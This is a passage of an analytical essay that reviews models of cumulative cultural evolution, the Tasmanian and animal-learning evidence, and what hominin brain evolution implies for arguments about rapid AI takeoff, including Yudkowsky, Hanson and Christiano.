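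But growth past that point can be very slow. At a fidelity of 0.99, the stock in this example gains 2% and loses 1% with each transmission. If a transmission takes one generation of 27 years, the number of skills doubles about every 1,900 years.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, studied the same balance in a richer simulation that tracked the skills of a whole group rather than those of individuals. Each group began with two of ten possible simple skills. At every step, the group either invented another of the ten, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one, with less useful skills more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland ran each group for 5,000 steps and varied the probabilities of the four events. They used the loss rate to represent fidelity, because people lose skills sooner when they copy them badly.

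Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and accumulation rose sharply as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss rate alone accounted for 75% of the variation in how much culture built up, compared with 30% for the rate of combination. How often groups invented something from scratch made no significant difference.

The position of that threshold follows mostly from arithmetic. Every event adds a skill or removes one, so a group with a loss rate above 0.5 must lose skills overall, while one with a loss rate of 0.4 can gain up to 200 skills per thousand events. Any model with gains and losses will have a break-even point. Lewis and Laland also saw that a lower loss rate in this design automatically means more creativity, so they ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most. But they noted that nobody had measured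 typical copying fidelity in any species, so the model can't show which side of the threshold chimpanzees or *Homo erectus* belong on.

Their results also show that passing the threshold does not guarantee runaway growth. In one comparison, they assumed that a culture with more skills goes through more events in a given time. At the same loss rate of 0.4, the number of skills then grew exponentially in groups that mostly combined and modified existing skills, but levelled off in groups that relied more on invention from scratch, because there were only ten basic skills to invent.

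Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that faithful copying matters. Typically, one volunteer makes a paper aeroplane or a basket, the next learns from it, and researchers check whether the products improve along the chain. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this work, improvement is more likely when volunteers can teach or talk. But *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found that baskets improved as much with relatively low-fidelity copying as with teaching, although teaching made them more robust. People chose different materials if the previous basket had performed badly. A model based on copying leaves out this ability to reason about what had gone wrong.

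### How many people they can copy

A large group can make up for poor copying. If two people try to learn a skill and each succeeds 90% of the time, both fail in only 1% of cases, so the group loses the skill about as rarely as a line of single learners who each succeed 99% of the time. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how group size affects whether a skill survives and whether it improves.

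As in the model by Powell and colleagues, learners copy the most skilled person in their group and usually fall short. The results of the *N* learners follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The parameter *α* is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied, and it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The parameter *β* is the spread of results, which is large when people make very different mistakes.

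The formula for the change in average skill follows from three properties of this curve:

1. The average of the curve is 0.577*β* above its most common value.
2. The best of *N* people is, on average, *β* ln *N* above the group's average.
3. The next generation's average is therefore the old best, minus *α*, plus 0.577*β*.

Adding the second and third steps gives the change in average skill per generation:

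change = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is what imperfect copying loses and the second is what the group gains by having more people to choose from. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

*N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

A skill with *α*/*β* = 6 needs about 226 learners, and one with *α*/*β* = 7 needs about 616. Each further unit of difficulty multiplies the number by 2.7. The same fall in population can therefore leave easy skills improving while hard ones decay, as in this example with changes in units of *β*:

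| Learners | Easier skill (*α*/*β* = 6) | Harder skill (*α*/*β* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +2.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | −0.52 |

Many people learn from their parents instead of seeking out the best practitioner. Henrich shows that if people copy the best practitioner only some of the time and their parents otherwise, change is proportionally slower but the critical number stays the same.

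Henrich's formula gives a sharp threshold between losing and gaining skill, but gains increase slowly beyond it. Because *N* enters as a logarithm, going from a thousand learners to a million adds only 6.9*β* per generation. A skill also tends to become harder to copy as it becomes more elaborate, which raises *α* until improvement stops. Henrich expects larger groups to reach higher levels of skill before improvement stops, so unlimited accumulation would require the population or the quality of copying to keep rising.

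### Tasmania and its critics

Henrich built his model to explain Tasmania's technology. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

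The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians lost some skills they once had. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear from the sites at about the same time. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that simpler skills can keep improving. Henrich estimates that a given skill had 800 to 1,000 learners, based on an estimated population of 4,000.

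Henrich argues that a cold, maritime climate does not explain Tasmania's missing tools. Tierra del Fuego is colder, and people there also hunted seals and birds, yet they made bone-tipped arrows, barbed spears, nets and canoes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich also mentions the Torres Islands in the Pacific, where the inhabitants must have arrived in seaworthy canoes but had only flimsy bamboo craft by the early twentieth century. He considers the evidence for that case too thin to support any particular model.

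The Tasmanian evidence is disputed. Some archaeologists think the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, although Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing. According to a review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools, and their stone tools, clothes and canoes became more complex. The deeper problem is that nobody has measured *α* and *β* for any Tasmanian skill. The critical number could therefore be above or below 1,000, and the model would fit whether or not Tasmanians lost the skill.

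Comparing several societies can avoid relying on evidence from one island. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the types of fishing and shellfishing tool in ten island societies in Oceania at about the time of European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more types of tool, and more complex ones, though the fit is loose. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had 8,000 people and only 19 types. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern among farmers and herders. The pattern is less clear among hunter-gatherers. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites work on small populations that maintained very complex technology, and also a criticism that more realistic assumptions weaken the effect of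 population size.

The philosopher Krist Vaesen tested those assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) by varying how skill is distributed and how selectively people copy. Henrich's model largely held up, but the one by Powell and colleagues did not. In their 2016 critique, Vaesen and his colleagues argued that both models link population to culture only under implausible conditions.

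*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports similar evidence from an experiment in which volunteers making paper aeroplanes could study planes by one, two or four earlier makers. Flight distances improved along the chains only when volunteers had a single maker to learn from. Four planes may have been too many to keep in mind at once. The result is a reason not to assume that everyone can find and copy the best example, though a short session with strangers is very different from growing up among skilled adults. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* also reports other experiments in which larger or partly connected groups did better. Population size probably matters for some skills under some conditions, but the case for a single critical size is much weaker.

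### Animals that learn what they cannot invent

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on the idea that only humans have cumulative culture. If the idea were right, no other animal should be able to learn from its companions a skill that it could not invent on its own.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts if a chimpanzee found a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball inside and shut the drawer. None managed it in three months. The team then trained one member of each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned from them. Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push one tab out of the way before pushing a second tab would uncover sugar water. No untrained bee opened it, even after many days. The team could train bees only by adding an extra reward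 for the first push. About a third of the bees that spent time with a trained partner learned both steps, though they never received that extra reward.

In both cases, however, humans supplied the invention. The animals met one part of the usual definition by learning something they could not have invented themselves, but the definition also requires repeated improvement, and neither team showed a second generation improving on what it learned. This suggests that invention may be what holds other species back. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) make that argument in *Beyond social learning*, drawing on earlier work in which a string-pulling technique spread from one trained bumblebee to most of her colony's foragers, although almost no bee could discover it alone. Bees seem to copy using the same general learning that links a flower's colour to nectar. Singh and colleagues accept that accumulation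 needs faithful copying, but they think it depends just as much on flexible thinking and on how often learners meet. If they are right, a model that varies only copying fidelity wrongly credits fidelity with part of the human advantage.

Wild chimpanzees may have gone a little further. Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues (2024) compared genetic links between populations at 35 sites in Africa with the ways those populations get food. Foraging that needed no tools, or only simple ones, was only weakly related to these links. But populations that used several tools in sequence, such as a stout stick to open a termite nest and a thin one to fish in it, tended to have exchanged migrants in the past few thousand years. The pattern fits the idea that complex skills are rare inventions that spread when females move between groups. The evidence is indirect, because nobody observed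 the skills spreading or a simpler version turning into a more complex one.

Some accumulation takes very little thought. In experiments with homing pigeons, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a naive one, and the route home became more direct over successive pairs. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this in simulated birds that had memory and a tendency to follow each other but no sophisticated communication. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that culture in general accumulates because it is transmitted repeatedly, not because of special mental abilities. But a route stops improving once it is as direct as it can be.

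In a paper published online in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued from such cases that, in general, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, while many animals have culture that accumulates for a while and then reaches a limit. They applied the same comparison to other kinds of inheritance. A young leafcutter ant queen starts a new colony with a piece of her mother's fungus garden, and the crop has changed a great deal over millions of years, but the ants have not developed new kinds of farming. Morgan and Feldman suggested that people escape such limits because they can plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals, so a new technique can always become a step in a longer one.

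This moves the threshold in premise 3. The start of accumulation would no longer separate humans from other animals, and the leap would need an explanation of why human culture stopped levelling off. The new threshold is also harder to date. Archaeologists can look for tools too complex for one person to invent alone, as Paige and Perreault did when they placed cumulative culture at about 600,000 years ago. But a culture that will level off can look identical to one that won't while both are growing. The stone handaxe tradition lasted well over a million years, and an observer midway through would have had no reason to expect more than small refinements. Explaining the change by nested goals also brings back the design version of the argument, since something in the brain must make such planning possible.

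### Brains and culture changing together

Brain size and culture may have driven each other's growth. The models of fidelity and population treat the brain as fixed, but *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates changes in both. A larger brain needs more energy, which makes survival harder, but it can also hold more knowledge that helps an individual survive. Individuals can learn alone, from a parent or, later, from more knowledgeable members of the group. Their genes determine brain size and how much they rely on each kind of learning. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals with small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to copy.

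In most simulated species, individuals continued to learn mainly on their own. But under a narrow range of conditions, knowledge accumulated through copying. Selection then favoured larger brains that could store more knowledge, and these larger brains let the species preserve and add to what it knew. Groups also grew, because better-informed members found more food. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe this feedback as a take-off.

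Copying was hard to establish because the first individual with a talent for it gains nothing if nobody around it knows anything worth copying. If the ancestors already relied on social learning, copying took over at a fidelity of about 0.85, but if they began by learning alone, it needed a fidelity close to 1. A species with a fidelity of 0.9 could therefore end up in either state, depending on its history. Copying also took over more easily when individuals were good at learning alone, because their discoveries gave others something to copy. When a few individuals with the most knowledge had most of the offspring, populations tended to get stuck as large-brained, solitary learners. This competition favoured gaining knowledge whatever the drawbacks, and learning alone was the quickest way to gain it when nobody else knew much.

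The simulated species resemble real primates in some ways. Those that relied mostly on social learning showed a correlation of 0.72 between brain size and group size, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in living primates. In line with this general idea, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that in zoos, Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. But Muthukrishna and colleagues chose a wide range of plausible settings instead of measuring them, and other theories predict similar correlations. Take-off is rare in their results partly because of the settings they chose, as they acknowledge when they compare the numbers of social and solitary species.

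A take-off of this kind could take hundreds of thousands of years, because it depends on genes for brain size spreading through a population, so it would not look sudden to anyone living through it. Püschel and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the fossils, with brain size increasing slowly at first and faster later. Once childbirth and other biological limits stop the brain from growing, Muthukrishna and colleagues expect knowledge to keep increasing through division of labour and longer education, which can change much faster than brain size.

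The fidelity of social learning probably rose in stages. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, joint attention and an understanding of other people's minds among the earlier improvements, and simplified lessons, general principles and formal schooling among the later ones. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that selection favours accurate copying only under fairly restrictive conditions, such as when learning alone carries a high fitness penalty. This might explain why many animals learn from each other but few build on what they learn.

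Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, give genes a smaller part and do without a moment of take-off. They distinguish two ways for a skill to spread. In the slow one, children learn from their parents, and good techniques spread because families that have them raise more children. In the fast one, learners choose whom to copy, so an improvement can spread within a lifetime by attracting learners to the person who has it. They propose that the slow process gradually assembled the fast one in five steps:

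1. Useful skills spread from parents to children.
2. Children also picked up their parents' habits of attention, such as watching certain adults for certain skills.
3. People began to follow explicit rules about whom to copy, such as learning toolmaking from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools.
4. With these rules, learners could find the best practitioner and copy even small improvements.
5. Abilities that help with learning, including imitation, improved and spread in the same way.

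Explicit rules mattered because groups were large. Birch and Heyes cite an estimate of 60 to 120 people in the social networks of *Homo heidelbergensis*, too many for a child to find the best toolmaker by noticing where its parents look. They think people refined the rules over hundreds of thousands of years, beginning about 700,000 years ago. In their account, genes contributed larger brains, longer childhoods and better general thinking, but people learned how to imitate much as they later learned how to read. They call this a hypothesis worth investigating. Its dates rest partly on brain scans showing that modern people use working memory when they make late Acheulean tools, and Birch and Heyes admit that *H. heidelbergensis* may have made the tools differently.

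Birch and Heyes's account poses a problem for the design version. If cumulative culture depended mostly on learned habits, no mutation had to create a special organ for it, and an infant born well before the leap might have been able to take part in the later culture if raised in it. The account also explains why the effects took so long to appear. But Birch and Heyes still think conditions had to be just right at several different stages, and that other species may have stopped at any of them, so their account still includes several thresholds.

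### From models to history

Lewis and Laland, Henrich, and Muthukrishna and colleagues all found that, in their models, a small change in one quantity could switch a culture from losing skills to gaining them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because each model assumed both gains and losses, which is enough to produce a break-even point, and none had independent measurements that would place hominins near it. The models make a cultural threshold believable. They also remove one possible objection to premise 3 by showing that a large change in outcome doesn't require a large change in the brain, but they can't show that such a change in outcome happened.

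If Henrich's formula is right, each skill has its own critical population, set by its difficulty, so there is no single threshold for a whole culture. A population growing from 200 to 2,000 passes critical sizes of 226, 616 and 1,674, along with those for skills of intermediate difficulty. The complete toolkit would therefore grow steadily, even though each skill in it has a sharp threshold. The islands that Kline and Boyd studied fit this pattern better than a split into two groups, one with simple technology and one with complex technology.

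A threshold for the whole culture needs feedback, in which better skills increase the population, the quality of copying or the rate of invention, and these increases lead to better skills. Such feedback is plausible, and population growth after farming began is probably an example. But each round could take thousands of years while it depended on genes or slow population growth, which is consistent with the long gap between the first signs of cumulative culture and the first farms. The models therefore fit a slow history as well as a fast one.

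Stronger evidence would be a measured rise in copying accuracy or in contact between groups, shortly before a clear increase in how fast people added new techniques. Archaeologists don't have this evidence. Paige's estimates of when the rate changed covered most of the past three million years, and nobody knows how accurately any extinct hominin copied.

The models give more support to premise 4, the claim that the threshold applies to minds in general. The balance between losing and improving skills would matter in any population that learns by copying, whatever its members' brains were like.

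## What hominin evolution says about returns to intelligence

Premise 4 requires that the human threshold, or something like it, also applies to machines. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues in detail from hominin evolution to AI. It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again. Whether that process accelerates or dies away depends on how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky thinks hominin brains are evidence that the gains would be large.

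### From fossils to self-improving AI

His inference runs as follows:

1. Natural selection improved hominin brains by the same blind method throughout.
2. Later improvements did not take ever longer. He allows about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.
3. The returns on selecting for better brains were therefore not falling steeply.
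4. An AI that improves itself replaces the steady pressure of selection with its own ability, which grows with each improvement, so its progress should accelerate.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 online debate in which Yudkowsky illustrated the last step with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to the distance it has covered, the graph is an exponential curve.

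A simple calculation shows how much depends on the returns. Suppose a mind's intelligence equals *W*^*a*, where *W* is the total work that has gone into improving it and *a* sets the returns on that work. Both quantities start at 1. Natural selection adds one unit of work per unit of time, whereas a self-improving mind adds as many units as it has intelligence. After ten units of time, the results are:

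| Returns (*a*) | Intelligence under steady selection | Intelligence of a self-improving mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 512 |
| 1 | 11 | 22,000 |

Self-improvement hardly matters at *a* = 0.5 but matters enormously at *a* = 1, and at *a* = 2 the formula gives infinite intelligence after one unit of time. So Yudkowsky is right to concentrate on returns. But fossils can only provide evidence about the middle column, where *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 1 give similar results, and nobody has measured hominin intelligence well enough to tell them apart. Yudkowsky's own evidence, which he admits is hand-waving, is that throat shapes, tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes look roughly linear over time, or somewhat better than linear.

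His argument from genetics is stronger. By the approximations he uses, a mutation that increases offspring by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. A 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals, or about 24,000 years at 27 years per generation. A 0.3% advantage would take ten times as long and have only a 0.6% chance of spreading. If later mutations had brought much smaller advantages than earlier ones, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

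But *s* measures differences in offspring, not in intelligence. Where hominins competed by outwitting each other, being slightly cleverer than a rival could have brought many more offspring. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection, in which everyone may prefer the mate who seems smartest, even by a small margin. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such advantage from being slightly better, so he would discount the evidence to the extent that hominins evolved this way.

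### What brain growth measures

Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more worth having. He doesn't treat the growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra tissue provides. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and use less energy. Hominin brains grew instead. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. In *New report*, his announcement of the work, Yudkowsky presented this idea as new to readers.

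The return from brain size to thinking is separate from the return from thinking to offspring. Yudkowsky illustrates the gap between thinking and offspring with John von Neumann, who was reputedly one of the cleverest people ever and had one child. The fourfold growth in hominin brain size (Yudkowsky's round figure) could therefore reflect many combinations of the two returns. He draws mostly negative conclusions. Hominins did not need a hundred times more brain tissue to become human, and a brain 25% larger cannot automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large.

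Even the claim about better wiring is uncertain, because brains can grow when food becomes easier to obtain, without working any better. Herculano-Houzel's group, for example, suggested that human ancestors found a way to feed more neurons. In González-Forero's model, brains triple in size without direct selection for larger brains.

Social life could have raised the benefit instead. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, larger brains increase fitness because the group has more knowledge to store. The same brain would then benefit an animal with nobody to learn from less, and the fitness gain would be partly due to the group's culture.

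If a baby's head can barely pass through the birth canal, brains may stop growing even though more intelligence would still be useful. Yudkowsky doubts that humans are at this limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains. He infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong very recently. He also thinks it plausible that brains have lately been getting smaller as they became more efficient, which needn't mean that people became less intelligent. If so, the returns to brain tissue were weakening while human power grew fastest. These are returns in offspring, which are a poor guide to power over the world in that period.

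### Algorithms in 2013, size in 2025

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly algorithmic, meaning in how the brain processes information. He argued that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the process should have taken much less time. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses size instead, and describes the human brain as a larger and "slightly upgraded" version of the same hardware.

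The two can be reconciled because they describe the brain at different levels. The supplement's remark is about gross anatomy, though it also mentions wiring differences. The 2013 report also calls human brains scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and any number of small neural changes. T. H. Huxley's nineteenth-century dissections support the anatomical point. He concluded that human and ape brains differ in degree, not in kind, according to Scientific American's *What's Special, Or Not, About Human Brain Anatomy*. Changes to wiring could account for most of the difference in thinking without rearranging the brain's large structures.

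The confidence about causes has changed. "Almost certainly algorithmic" is a much stronger claim than the supplement makes, and the argument for it was never very good. Under the formula that Du and colleagues used, selection of ordinary strength would take about 1.8 million years to triple brain size, close to the time hominins took. Stronger selection would have been faster, but food shortages or difficult births could have slowed it down. The time it took therefore doesn't show that hominins were waiting for better algorithms.

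If most of the gain came from algorithms, enlarging an AI model might do little until someone improved its design. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it pointless to predict AI by extrapolating computing power, because each better algorithm changes how much hardware is needed. But he allowed that a suitable design might start improving itself if someone ran it on vastly more hardware. In the supplement, he and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research.

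### Selection and engineering

The shorter interval between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* shows falling difficulty only if selection on brains was about equally strong in both periods. It probably grew stronger, because hominins who relied more on intelligence would have competed more on intelligence. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. The last 1.8 million years would then include about as much selection on brains as the whole period since multicellular life began, and each unit of selection could have produced only a tiny gain in intelligence.

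He replies that there is a limit to how fast selection can produce complex machinery. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, then A must become common before selection can favour B, and the same applies to every part that depends on earlier ones. This could explain why human brains still resemble those of chimpanzees after intense selection. He also repeats the point about small advantages, arguing that heavy selection with sharply falling returns would have left humans only slightly smarter than chimpanzees, if it produced much evolution at all.

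He accepts that if selection on brains did intensify, the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be large because a lot of selection went into it at an ordinary, constant rate of return, rather than because a small change had a huge effect. This fits badly with the argument for a threshold. His 2013 argument can still hold, since it only needs returns that don't collapse, but the same evidence can't support a sudden jump in ability in premise 3.

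The final step of the argument, from natural selection to human engineers, requires another assumption. Yudkowsky argues that anything natural selection produced should be easier for people to produce, because they can plan ahead. Animals almost never have freely rotating wheels, because half a wheel is useless and selection cannot plan for a whole one, whereas an engineer can imagine one. He grants that selection started long before engineers did.

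Even if engineers find the whole task easier than natural selection did, they may not find each stage easier by the same proportion. Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, because selection took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, and humans share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees. But he admits that this timetable could occur even if both stages were easier for engineers than for selection. Engineers might match *Homo erectus* on many problems with methods that don't extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do, much as chess programs beat people without resembling them. He considers such a mismatch unlikely without specific evidence for it.

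His own examples suggest that irregularities are common. Complex cells and multicellular bodies may each have taken evolution about a billion years, yet engineers had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Bacteria copy themselves completely, which no machine could do when he wrote. We therefore can't convert a million years of evolution into a fixed number of years of research. The hominin record might still lower our estimate of how hard human-level intelligence is in absolute terms, but it gives little reason to expect engineers to get through the last stretch faster than the earlier ones.

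### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read the same history differently in the 2008 debate. He measured population and resource use, and found long periods of steady growth separated by rare shifts to a faster rate. He listed perhaps four such shifts: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He projected another shift from this pattern, possibly within a century, after which the economy would double every week to month.

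That would be extraordinarily fast, but it differs from one machine taking over. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. In his view, growth in the later shifts came from many people adding to a common stock of knowledge. Farming began once people had accumulated enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place. Industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support. He said he didn't know enough about the first humans to explain their case, so extending this account to them requires evidence about culture that he did not supply.

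Hanson argued that if a better mind were the main source of growth, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three increases were similar in size. Population growth since the first farms fits his view reasonably well, because it became about twenty times faster after 1800 with no new kind of brain. The figures are much less reliable for the arrival of humans 2 million years ago, which is the shift that matters most here.

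Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had drawn the wrong graph. He thought farming mattered because it fed a hundred times as many people and, more importantly, produced surpluses that could support specialists. But people had improved their tools and methods, not their brains. An AI able to rewrite itself would also improve the system making the improvements, so he saw no reason for it to follow the earlier pattern. Hanson answered that an AI able to rewrite itself would not necessarily know which changes would help.

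Hanson also offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, but his team never got far ahead of the rest of the world, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the team's ability to make new ones. The case supports Hanson's view of human teams, but it can't show how strong this effect would be in a machine that edits its own workings.

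They also disagreed about how easily one group can copy another's advances. Hanson noted that farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did, and attributed this mainly to information spreading more easily. Yudkowsky agreed in 2013 that countries can catch up by borrowing knowledge, but pointed out that chimpanzees could not borrow hominin genes. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a written discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues similarly that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. With such a species nearby, he argues, they would have developed more gradually. On this reading, part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects the two species' isolation from each other rather than a fact about minds in general.

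### Sharing the credit for the Moon landing

The achievements of the whole human species, such as the Moon landing, overstate the difference between an individual human brain and a chimpanzee brain, because there are far more humans than chimpanzees and humans can pass knowledge to each other. Yudkowsky devotes a section of his 2013 report to this problem. The more of these achievements one attributes to writing and population size, the less one can attribute to better brains.

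The contributions of brains and culture can't be cleanly separated, because each depends on the other. Yudkowsky imagines connecting chimpanzees so that they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, and suspects that they still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. Brains may therefore be necessary for cultural accumulation even if accumulation accounts for most of humans' power. But this concerns what happens when a brain becomes good enough to take part in culture, and we can't infer from it how much a brain that already takes part would gain from further improvement.

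Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees a zero-to-one difference, and ties it to symbolic language and cumulative innovation. Because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once, he concludes that a mind that surpassed humans would not differ from them in the way humans differ from chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky had considered this objection and thought humans might be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People explain things slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs could copy whole skills, or make thousands of copies of their best researcher. He saw a weakness in this reply, since going from no accumulation to a little may multiply a civilisation's output far more than going from a little to a lot. Printing is some evidence against that, because it brought large gains long after speech and writing. It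 also suggests that big improvements in sharing knowledge are still possible, so Vinding's claim is too strong. But printing didn't change people's brains, so its gains don't help estimate the returns to a better brain.

### Only the winners can ask

The fact that human-level intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself favour odds of one in ten over one in a billion. There may be many planets on which apes, or something like them, never evolve it, but because of an observer selection effect, anyone who looks back at the evolution of intelligence belongs to a species in which it succeeded. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Yudkowsky notes that some approaches call for no adjustment for this effect.

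We may be able to learn something from the timing even if we can't from the success. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this in 2012, building on Hanson's work from 1998. In Yudkowsky's summary, some lockpickers have a short time to open several very difficult locks. If one lock needs anything from 0 to 200 hours and another needs 0 to 20, with all times in each range equally likely, only about one lockpicker in 2,000 opens both within two hours. Those few spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock, although one is ten times harder than the other. If the harder lock were ten times harder still, far fewer lockpickers would succeed, but the successful ones' times would be the same.

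If evolution required several very unlikely steps, a species that got through them all should find them spread fairly evenly over its planet's history. Life on Earth is about 4 billion years old. With five such steps falling at random, the chance of a particular step taking less than 5 million years is about 0.6%. Yudkowsky concludes that the passage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too quick to have been one of these steps. He thinks the same is probably true of the 50 million years or so since our ancestors resembled mice, where the equivalent chance is about 6%. Any extremely unlikely step would then have come earlier, and the final stretch would have been about as easy as its speed suggests.

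The short interval is a good answer to the worry that the hominin leap was so unlikely that it would normally take a billion years, but a weaker one if the opportunity was brief. Suppose that a lineage of clever apes must acquire language, cooperation and a rich diet within a few million years, or else die out or settle into another way of life. Every lineage that succeeded would have done so quickly, even if nearly all the others failed, so a short interval would be compatible with very poor odds. Birch and Heyes's view that conditions had to be just right at several stages allows for something like this.

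Yudkowsky's argument from the absence of rivals has a related problem. He reasoned that if returns to selection had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, and it would be surprising to find just one dominating. But Neanderthals and Denisovans had brains of about our size and survived until recently, so there were several close competitors 100,000 years ago. Only one species remains, but that may have more to do with what happened when these groups met than with returns to intelligence.

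In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also used the human case to show how badly cautious forecasts can fail. He wrote a dialogue between two observers who had watched the universe up to the first humans. The sceptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without inventing complex machines, and turns out to be completely wrong. But the same scepticism about every earlier kind of brain would have been correct. The human case is memorable because it was the exception, so we need an independent reason to think that a new kind of mind will be another exception.

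## Whether evolution was selecting for what humans became good at

Paul Christiano accepts that human power rose abruptly, but in a 2018 essay he attributes this to how natural selection works rather than to the nature of minds. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the main passage and criticises it. If Christiano is right, premise 4 fails, because the leap depended on the path evolution took, and AI developers are taking a different one.

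### Christiano's explanation

Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is the best argument for a sudden takeoff. He replies that what chimpanzees need to survive and breed has little to do with inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There is some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at these things without giving them more offspring, and selection would not have spread those changes.

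The value of a skill can also change quickly as an animal and its surroundings change. Suppose selection improves each skill in proportion to its share of the differences in number of offspring, and a skill that accounted for all of those differences would improve by one unit per million years. If toolmaking accounts for 1% of the differences for five million years, it improves by 0.05 units. If it then accounts for 50% for two million years, it improves by a full unit. The rate of improvement rises fiftyfold, although overall selection is equally strong throughout and no brain has passed a threshold.

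Christiano's general rule is that a process can improve smoothly on the measure it optimises while other measures change abruptly. He says that features of human technology that nobody is trying to improve change rapidly all the time. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. Developers would have optimised the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee for usefulness, so it would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

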